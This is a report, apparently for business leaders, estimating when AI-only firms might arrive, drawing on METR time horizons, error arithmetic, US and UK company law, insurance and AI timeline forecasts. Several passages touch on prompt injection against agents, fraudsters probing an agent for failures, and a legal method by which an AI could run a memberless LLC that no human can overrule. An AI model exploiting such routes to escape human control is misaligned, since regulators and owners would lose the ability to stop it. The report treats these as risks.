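All four dates are for a 50% success rate, which few customers would accept from a supplier. Suppose, for illustration, that the steepness of the curve is 1. An agent that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. To complete month-long tasks 99% of the time, it would need a 50% horizon of 99 months, which is 6.6 doublings beyond a one-month horizon.

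| Task length and success rate | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Working year, 50% | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Working month, 99% (illustrative curve) | September 2029 | Spring 2032 |
| Working year, 99% (illustrative curve) | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2034 |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks, but it expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend. If that is right, requiring higher reliability delays the dates by two years at the fast pace and almost four at the slow one.

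The starting point is uncertain too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If today's figure were equally uncertain, the dates at the fast pace would span about 13 months. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours came from a harder set of tasks, but it suggests that her first guess was fairly close.

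The doubling time matters more, but each doubling may not be an equal step in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly regularly with length, which makes it more reasonable to extend the trend from 27 hours. But nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for tasks that take a person a year.

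### Why a long horizon does not date a firm

METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. One reason is that its human testers come to each task with little background, as a new employee or freelance contractor would. An experienced claims handler who knows which repair firms overcharge can do much more in eight hours than a newcomer.

Another reason is that horizons differ widely between kinds of work. METR found similar growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A firm needs all its essential work done, so the essential task with the shortest horizon may matter more than the coding tasks with the longest.

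METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, which software can pass even if no customer would want to use it.

In one respect, though, the dates may be too late. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. Much of an insurer's year similarly consists of thousands of separate claims, few of which would take one person a month. An AI-only insurer might therefore not need a 2,000-hour horizon for most of its work. It would need to do short tasks with very few mistakes, and also complete a few long tasks, such as designing a new policy or recovering from a year of bad pricing.

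### How small errors add up

Suppose that handling a complicated claim takes 200 steps, from the first phone call to the final payment, and that an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance of finishing without an error is:

0.99^200 = 0.13, or 13%

Now suppose that the agents catch and repair nine in ten errors. Only one step in 1,000 then goes wrong for good:

0.999^200 = 0.82, or 82%

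Checking greatly reduces errors here, but perhaps not enough. If the insurer handles 1,000 of these claims a month, about 180 will still contain an uncorrected error. To reduce that number to ten, the insurer could leave errors uncorrected in no more than one step in 20,000.

The calculation treats all steps as equally hard and assumes that a single uncorrected error spoils the claim. In practice, a misspelt street name matters less than a payment to the wrong account. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step doesn't make mistakes at other steps more likely.

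METR's results suggest that AI agents don't fail at random. On tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, which took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like this cannot do some tasks, however many times it tries.

An average error rate of 1% over 200 steps means two errors per claim. If all the errors fell on one claim in ten, with 20 errors each, 90% of claims would go through without error, compared with 13% if errors were independent. The remaining tenth would fail every time, so the firm would do better still if it could recognise those claims in advance. An AI-only insurer would have nobody to pass them to, so it would have to avoid selling the policies that produce them.

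Extra checking helps only if the checkers miss different errors. A second checker that independently caught nine in ten of the remaining errors would raise the 82% to 98%. If it caught only half of them, because it ran on the same model and shared some of the first checker's blind spots, the figure would be about 90%. If it shared every blind spot, the figure would stay at 82% despite the cost of the extra checking. The two agents that ran Anthropic's vending machine had shared blind spots. A firm could use models from different developers, check payments against bank records with ordinary software, or plant deliberate mistakes to measure how many the agents catch.

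Checkers also raise false alarms. A checker that wrongly rejected 2% of correct steps would send back about four of them per claim. Redoing each one would take time and give the agent another chance to make a mistake.

### What the horizon leaves out

A firm has to remember what it has agreed. If an agent promises in February to pay a supplier early in return for a discount, another agent should object when a new price list arrives in October without the discount. Storing the agreement is easy. BCG pointed out in 2025 that Microsoft already had an index able to handle tens of millions of documents. It is harder for an agent to know that there is something to look for. The agent running Andon's shop had written an attendance policy but didn't consult it until people told it to. METR's time horizons don't show whether an agent would be more useful after six months in a job than on its first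 day, because both people and agents start each task with little background.

Coordination between agents works better when people are directing them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. More of its researchers were also running four or more agents at once, but people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. BCG's evidence for coordination without people was thinner. BCG mentioned CaseFlood, a start-up that offers law firms teams of agents to find and sign up clients, but the claim that this doubles the share of potential clients who sign came from CaseFlood's own sales pitch.

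Agents can settle disagreements by voting, but the value of a vote also depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If three agents are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. If all three misread the same clause in a contract, the vote only makes the wrong reading look more reliable. Skyfall's agents had a different problem. They kept handing a job back and forth, and neither had the authority to end the dispute.

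Judgement is harder to measure, because nobody can mark the answers automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR (2026) had seen Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. But agents are improving at this kind of work. METR called newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

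AI models have improved rapidly at coding and mathematics partly because developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds. This is easy when a computer can check an answer within seconds. A business can judge its decisions by profit, but the result may take a year to appear and be hard to separate from the effects of the weather, a competitor's sale and a change in interest rates. If an agent raises prices today, customers may not leave until their contracts come up for renewal. Many of a chief executive's decisions have similarly delayed and unclear results, which is a good reason to expect the "AI CEO" to arrive later than the agents it would manage.

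Manipulation differs from ordinary error because somebody is looking for the mistake. Suppose only one fraudulent message in 1,000 would fool an insurer's agent. A fraudster who sends 1,000 different messages has a 63% chance that at least one will work, and may then be able to reuse that message on every copy of the agent. Fraudsters can fool a human clerk too, but they can't practise on the same clerk 1,000 times without attracting attention. Attackers can also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads.

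Vendo, one of Andon's newer agents, resisted journalists' tricks better than the early vending agent did, but that is weak evidence that it would resist organised fraud. Even an agent with a high average success rate could still be vulnerable, because attackers concentrate on the cases where it fails.

Only some industries depend on physical work, but in those it may take longest to automate. In 2025 BCG reported that Amazon used 750,000 robots to help fulfil about three-quarters of its orders. Those robots work in warehouses designed for them. Robots had not yet replaced people in jobs that need dexterity or quick adaptation. Many followed prewritten scripts, so an AI agent couldn't simply tell one to find out why a pipe was leaking. BCG thought agents might make the decisions in such industries while people or partly autonomous robots did the physical work.

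### What AI companies still need people for

The companies that build AI models are the strongest test of how far agents can replace staff. They can use new models before anyone else, their employees know how to work with them, and most of their work is digital. If they still need people at every stage, leaders should be sceptical of claims that a more ordinary company has been fully automated.

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about 23% of the time had more than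 doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement may not be real.

OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that were about three hours long. That is close to the 50% success rate that defines a time horizon, but the tasks were much shorter than the 27-hour METR horizon. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counted only tasks completed without intervention, and its researchers choose which tasks to delegate. Still, if agents need a METR horizon nine times as long as the task to have an even chance at ordinary research work, the 50% dates in the table would be almost a year later at the fast pace and almost two years later at the slow one.

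The averages also hide large differences, even between technical jobs in the same company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A leader who hears that agents can do "half the work" should ask which tasks they can do.

In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

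Google DeepMind similarly said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's graph are badly misleading. Benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

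One objection is that some of the tasks people hand to agents are impossible. If 15% of them were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and even a large improvement in ability might hardly show in the overall rate. Naam's gap is therefore probably too large as a measure of what agents can do. It is still relevant to somebody planning a firm, because customers also make impossible requests, and the firm has to recognise them.

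AI companies are an imperfect guide to other businesses. Frontier research is harder than most office work, so a bookkeeping service might need fewer people than OpenAI does. AI companies also keep some human control by choice. OpenAI wants people to decide whether to expand, pause or release its systems, and would presumably want this even if an agent could decide well.

### Whether the last human tasks limit the whole firm

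A process can go only as fast as the parts that still need a person. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* applies it to AI research. If AI does a share f of the work so quickly that its time hardly counts, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. The remaining 1% sets the limit, however fast the agents become. OpenAI expects the same in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's effort and become the main bottlenecks.

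Google DeepMind's figure shows how strong this effect can be. If all code changes took equally long and AI saved no time on the 88% that involve a person, fully automating the other 12% would make the work only about 14% faster. The real gain is probably larger, since AI presumably saves some time on the changes that involve a person too.

METR's study of Anthropic found that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding properly. Even if the estimate is right, Amdahl's law allows a twofold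 speed-up with people still doing half the work, which would be far from a company without people.

For an AI-only firm, f has to be exactly 1. For a dangerous rival with three employees, it doesn't.

The usual reply to the bottleneck argument is that a new firm doesn't have to copy an old one. BCG advised established companies to redesign whole processes around agents, or to set up a separate business for the work best suited to agents. A founder has more freedom, and can choose a product that doesn't require the tasks agents do badly. For example, an insurer could cover flight delays and pay a fixed sum whenever airline data showed a flight was more than three hours late. It would need no claims adjusters or photographs of damage, and would face few disputes over claims.

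This reply is convincing for simple, standard products, but less so where customers are paying for judgement. Someone whose house has burned down wants an insurer that can handle an unusual claim, and a firm that refuses such customers leaves them to its established rivals. Redesign also can't remove every difficult task. A person or an agent still has to choose the product, notice when it has stopped selling and work out how fraudsters are exploiting it.

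A leader can apply both arguments to their own company by listing the tasks that would still need a person if agents did everything they can do today, then asking whether a rival could sell something similar without each task. For example, if customers who bring in 30% of a home insurer's premiums would accept a simpler policy that needs no human judgement, an AI-only rival could compete for that 30% long before it could handle the rest.

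## Checking what law, banks, insurers and customers allow

Even if agents could do every task in a firm, the firm could not trade until a state registered it, a bank gave it an account and, in many industries, a regulator licensed it. Most of these rules require only one human name on a form, which the definition of an AI-only firm allows, so they stop less than leaders might expect. The serious obstacles are licences for skilled work, insurance and, in some industries, customers.

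### Directors and managers

In 2025 BCG wrote that no jurisdiction recognised AI as a legal person, and that AI therefore could not lead a company, sign binding documents or take on a director's legal duties. As of December 2026, it still appears that no jurisdiction recognises AI as a legal person. Whether an AI can lead a company depends on the type of company.

A corporation needs human directors. More than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home in Delaware (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), where the Delaware Code requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human. The UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one human director. Other companies can also sit on a UK board, so a single human could serve beside a company that AI runs. In 2015 Parliament passed a stricter rule requiring every director to be human, but the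 older rule still applies. If the only human director dies or resigns, the government can order the company to appoint another. If the company ignores the order, it commits an offence, and so does every officer at fault (Teacher Stern, *What happens when you are left with a sole corporate director?*).

A US founder can avoid the problem by forming a limited liability company (LLC) instead. An LLC protects its owners from its debts, as a corporation does, but a private contract called an operating agreement sets how the company makes decisions. The owner generally can't appoint an AI as the formal manager, because a manager has to be a legal person, but can agree that the company will do what the AI decides. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), Nay recalls arguing in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an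 AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay has an interest in the question, as head of a company that is helping Delaware write new rules for such firms.

A human director can also serve in name only, by approving whatever the agents propose. The director's personal risk is hard to judge. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* says Delaware courts hold directors liable for poor oversight only after a "sustained or systematic failure", such as never trying to set up a reporting system. Few directors fail that badly, but one who collects a fee and reviews nothing might. By May 2026 no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors had failed to oversee AI (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). If the director owns the whole firm, there are no other shareholders to sue, but if the firm went bankrupt, a trustee could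 bring the claim for its creditors.

### State laws against AI personhood

A legal person can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Idaho denied AI this status in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). These early laws mainly opposed rights for animals and the environment, and AI was almost an afterthought (AI Frontiers, *It's too early to ban AI personhood*). Newer bills focus on AI, and their supporters fear that companies would use AI personhood to escape responsibility (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood*). Tennessee's governor signed one of these bills in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026), although The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

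These laws prevent an AI from owning a firm, but they don't stop a company, which is already a legal person, from letting an AI make its decisions. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* reports that a bill in Ohio would go further and bar AI from serving as a manager. A Kentucky proposal would stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). An AI-only firm could operate under the Kentucky rule, but its owner would have more reason to watch what it did.

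### Could a company have no human owner?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law may already allow a company with no human members, as the owners of an LLC are called. The method works like this:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement commits the LLC to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The person transfers the AI system, and any money it needs, to the LLC.
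4. The person resigns, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The AI would control a company, which is a legal person, though the AI itself would still not be one. The company could own money and sign contracts, and no human inside it could overrule the AI's decisions.

Under the model law that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can change this default rule. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of AI, doubts that courts would read a law written for human owners in this way. Two LLCs could instead own each other, so that each always has a member, but a judge might not accept that either. Brooklyn Law School's technology clinic has considered an AI-run LLC that would produce inventions, and *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (Brooklyn Law School, 2025) acknowledges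 that its viability is uncertain because jurisdictions differ.

Bayern's argument gives companies less reason to worry about competition than it seems to, because the founder has to give up the profits in step four, and few people who start a business to make money would do that. Regulators have more reason to worry, because if an ownerless firm caused harm, they would have nobody to order to stop it.

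### Delaware's draft and the question of who pays

The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a more cautious version of an AI-run company, the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), with an AI agent as its legal manager. Each AIC would have exactly one member, either a human or an ordinary Delaware company. One AIC could not be the member of another, which would block the simplest form of mutual ownership. The member would sign official filings under penalty of perjury. If the agent stopped working, the member would have to run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days.

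AICs would exist only in a supervised test. Each could trade for up to 24 months in any lawful business except banking, and would have to tell customers beforehand that the state did not endorse it. Several states already recognise businesses governed by blockchain software, but Delaware's proposal is unusual in allowing an AI agent to be the manager. As of November 19, 2026, no legislator had introduced the draft (Quinn). It is likely to be introduced in 2027, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In October, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, James Comer, asked Delaware for documents and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on such state projects.

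The main dispute is about who pays when an AIC harms someone. Supporters say that a separate company gives the victim a clear party to sue. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the protection for owners is too generous (TechSpot). John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the aim was to keep owners from being automatically liable for the company's debts, as with any LLC.

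The draft may protect owners less than either of them assumes. An AIC's assets must always exceed its debts plus a minimum that the state sets. For example, if the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with $400,000 in assets and $250,000 in debts would pass by $50,000. If a customer then won a $600,000 judgment, the company would be $550,000 short. The draft requires the member to add enough money to keep the company adequately funded, and lets creditors enforce this. Read literally, that makes the member pay most of the judgment. A court might decide otherwise, because another clause makes the company's debts its own alone, but a founder would want the conflict resolved before relying on the draft's liability protection.

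Minimum funding also works badly if owners can divide a business into many companies. Claudio Zucca makes this argument in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so one owner could run hundreds, each with little money for a victim to claim. Delaware's committee could refuse such an owner during the test, but a permanent law might not require the committee's approval.

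In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose "machine corporations" altogether and want humans to keep control of companies. If a legislature put this view into law, the human signatory would have to make real decisions, and the strict form of an AI-only firm would become illegal.

### Signatures, tax forms and bank accounts

BCG was too pessimistic about signatures. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form contracts that bind the company using it, even if no person has reviewed them. In Delaware, an agent's signature counts only if the agent had actual or apparent authority, according to The Innovation Attorney. Actual authority comes from the company's documents, while apparent authority depends on what the company has led the other side to believe. If an owner privately limits an agent to $10,000 per order but lets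 it deal with a supplier as the company's buyer, the company may have to honour a $50,000 order.

A US company needs a person to complete its tax paperwork. The Internal Revenue Service requires the application for a company's tax number to name an individual who controls the company, and does not accept a stand-in. Agents can prepare the returns, but an officer or owner signs them under penalty of perjury.

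A company also needs a person to open a bank account. A US Treasury rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to identify at least one individual who controls each company that opens an account. Qu and colleagues point out that agents lack this kind of identity, which makes traditional banking hard for them to use. In practice, a founder passes the check and gives the agent a card, as the sponsors of the AI-run businesses did. Anyone who puts their name on an account but never checks it may have to explain any fraud that passes through it.

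Payment companies are building systems that would let a seller check an agent's permission. Google's AP2, for example, attaches a signed record of what the customer authorised. Qu and colleagues also mention x402, which lets software pay for online services directly in digital currency. An agent with a digital wallet could use x402 to buy computing without a bank, but it would still need ordinary money to pay most suppliers, rent and tax.

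In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe two ways to make agents accountable. A legal system could tie each agent to a registered person or company that answers for it, or it could give agents personhood and assets that a court can seize. AP2, which keeps a human or company behind every payment, fits the first approach. But Hadfield and Koh note that the law seldom holds people responsible for actions they could not foresee, and agents with broad instructions will take many such actions.

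### Insurance

The law doesn't require every business to have liability insurance, but customers often do. Technical.ly describes minimum cover as a standard condition that most businesses impose on one another. An AI-only firm without insurance might therefore be legal but unable to sell to large companies.

Insurers disagree about whether to cover AI risks. In 2025 several sought "absolute" exclusions for AI in their liability policies, while others began to sell cover for it, according to Business Insurance's *Companies seek to reduce AI-related D&O liability*. Armilla, for example, offered cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from AI tools that perform badly. Insurers that protect directors against personal claims have responded with exclusions, higher premiums and demands for information about how a company controls its AI (PropertyCasualty360, 2026, *AI risks and D&O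 insurance*). This makes it riskier to be a director in name only, because the director may have to pay a claim that an ordinary policy would have covered.

Another reason for insurers to be cautious, given in Zucca's abstract, is that many AI entities run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 AI-run firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never get more than 20, so $2 million is nearly always enough. If the firms all use one model, and the 1% is instead the chance of a defect that affects every firm at once, the average cost is still $1 million a year, but the insurer owes $100 million in a year when the defect occurs.

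An insurer could reduce this risk by limiting how many of its customers use the same model, or by capping what it pays for any one defect. Either would probably leave some AI-only firms with less cover than a human competitor. Insurers will also want claims records, which take years to build.

### Licences, and how Utah is loosening one

Licensing rules can force a firm to keep people involved in the work itself. Unlike a director, who can approve decisions without reading them, a doctor who signs prescriptions without reading them could lose the right to practise and face malpractice claims. Delaware's committee could exempt an AIC from a state licensing rule only if the agency that enforces it agreed, so an AI-only clinic would still have to persuade the medical regulator.

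Utah has begun to give that kind of permission, even though its own law denies AI personhood. Since October 5, 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions there without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, in Becker's Hospital Review. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Human checks become lighter as the number of patients grows:

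- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The early stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. An AI that averaged one serious error per 1,000 prescriptions would have a 61% chance of making none in those 500.

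The weekly sample would also be slow to find rare errors. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a week and the physician checked 50 of them. An error that occurred once in 1,000 prescriptions would appear in the sample about once every 20 weeks, and by then the AI would have made it about 20 times. That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting harm, but the same 500 cases would be far too few for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

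The stages need not take long. At 20 patients a day, a service would reach its 500th patient in 25 days. Getting permission for the next, more dangerous treatment will probably take much longer. Utah had already let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Its regulators have therefore moved from letting AI repeat a doctor's decision to letting it make a new one, but only for a mild condition.

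Other regulators could copy the method. An insurance regulator might let agents settle claims below $1,000 on these terms, then start the count again at $5,000. During the first stage, Nolla's service would not meet the test for an AI-only firm, because a physician does part of the work that patients pay for. By the last stage, the physician's role is closer to that of an outside inspector. Leaders should treat the service as a serious rival well before that stage.

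### Whether customers will accept it

BCG predicted, without customer data, that the public would resist AI-only firms most in health care and finance. Experiments have had mixed results. *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 paper by Xueming Luo and colleagues, studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia. Chatbots sold as well as proficient human staff when they didn't disclose that they were machines, but purchases fell by almost 80% when they disclosed it at the start of the call.

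That was before most people had used a modern chatbot. *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. When applicants could choose between a human interviewer and an AI, 78% chose the AI. But applicants don't pay for an interview, while insurance customers pay now and trust the company to pay later.

The 2019 result matters most where the law requires disclosure, as Delaware's draft would. Elsewhere, customers may not know or care how a company does its work. Medvi's tiny payroll did not keep customers away, for example, although human doctors wrote the prescriptions. In a business like home insurance, customers want confidence that somebody will pay the claim. BCG suggested that an established company could guarantee an AI-only firm's promises for a fee. That would help the new firm overcome distrust quickly, though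 the established company would be helping a rival.

### Which requirements stop a firm, and where

The table gives the position in the US in December 2026, unless it mentions another country.

| What the firm needs | Can an AI do it? | Can a human do it in name only? | What the human risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | It can prepare the forms | Yes | Penalties for false filings |
| Directors | No for a Delaware corporation, and a UK company needs one human. An LLC needs none | Yes, but the legal duties remain | Personal liability after a severe failure of oversight |
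| Contracts | Yes, for the company | No human needed for most | Little, if the company has set clear limits |
| Tax filings | It can prepare them | No, the named person must have real control | Prosecution for knowingly false returns |
| Bank account | It can use one but not open one | Yes in practice, once the person has passed the checks | Having to answer for fraud |
| Professional licence | Rarely, as in Utah's pilot | No | Loss of the licence and malpractice claims |
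| Liability insurance | It can apply, but cover may exclude AI | Yes, but insurers may ask who controls the AI | Claims that the policy does not cover |
| Someone to sue | No, the victim sues the company | Yes, as owner | Usually the money invested, or more after fraud |

Registration, tax and banking still need one human signatory, and the same person could sign for many firms. This would let AI-only firms multiply quickly, but it would also concentrate the risk. Someone who signs for 200 firms can't know much about any of them, and if the firms share a model, a fault in it could lead to claims against all 200 at once.

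Software and digital marketing firms need little more than that signatory, so their adoption lag could be short, although large customers may insist on insurance. A home insurer also needs licences, enough capital to pay claims and customers who trust it, so its lag should be much longer. Simple insurance products such as flight-delay cover may be an exception.

Health care and banking probably face the longest delays. Utah has started with one of the least dangerous decisions a doctor makes, and each step towards surgery or cancer treatment will need its own evidence. Delaware earns fees from registering AI-run companies, which gives it a reason to attract them, but it has excluded banking even from its test.

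## Turning published forecasts into a date range for one industry

Law, insurance and customers affect the adoption lag, but a leader also needs a capability date to get an arrival date. Most published AI forecasts are about capabilities, such as replacing programmers or doing every task a person can, and hardly any are about companies. The forecast dates for these capabilities range from 2027 to 2116.

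Some of that spread is real disagreement. The rest comes from comparing dates for different milestones, so the first thing to check in any forecast is exactly which milestone its date refers to.

### When AI could automate AI research

The most detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast when the "Automated Coder" milestone would arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, meaning he thought the milestone was as likely to come before then as after. Lifland's was mid-2030. Three months earlier, their medians had been late 2029 and early 2032. They moved their forecasts earlier partly because they now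 thought that time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. Kinniment and colleagues had reported an even shorter doubling time of 3.6 months in November.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030, while Halstead's was January 2029. They disagreed far more about how late the milestone might be. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, but Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. A colleague of Kokotajlo's at the AI Futures Project thought the biggest reason for their different dates was a "pure vibes-level difference" about where today's coding agents were heading.

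Their favourite method in August started from uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2. He thought the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace programmers at an uplift of about 20:

months until the Automated Coder = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)] = 5 × 4.25 = 21

Counted from August 2026, that is May 2028. METR had measured an uplift of at most 1.2, which it considered too low, but even starting from 1.2 would delay the milestone by only a year. Doubling every ten months instead of five would delay it to early 2030.

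The group revised its forecasts much more in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI good enough to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. The group's main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI had sped up progress there to 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

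Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the doubled pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so the algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, or perhaps ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up would require AI to do about 90% of the researchers' work, rather than the half that a doubling seems to imply. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

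One report is weak grounds for moving a company's plans by several years. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agreed that full automation of AI research was closer than it had seemed, but thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

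Since August, the AI Futures Project's dates have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody slowing it down on purpose. That may be unrealistic, since more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

METR published a more conservative model in February. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and its median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032. Thomas Kwa, who built it, avoided time horizons because a single assumption about how they grow could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's inputs were mostly educated guesses. He also assumed that AI would approach automating all research but never reach it, so the model cannot give a date for an AI-only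 research company.

### When AI could do ordinary office work

An insurer doesn't employ AI researchers, so its leaders may find a study of ordinary work more useful. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

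The study's standard was "minimally sufficient quality", which may not be enough to keep a customer. If errors were independent, an agent that had to complete 20 such tasks in a row would succeed 54% of the time at a 97% success rate per task, and 8% of the time at 88%. The study also found that AI improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few, so a company that tests agents on its own work every few months should have some warning.

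A panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a much later date for a broader milestone: AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median forecast was 2050, according to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can score such forecasts. The panel answered in April and May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026), so it had not seen METR's November findings.

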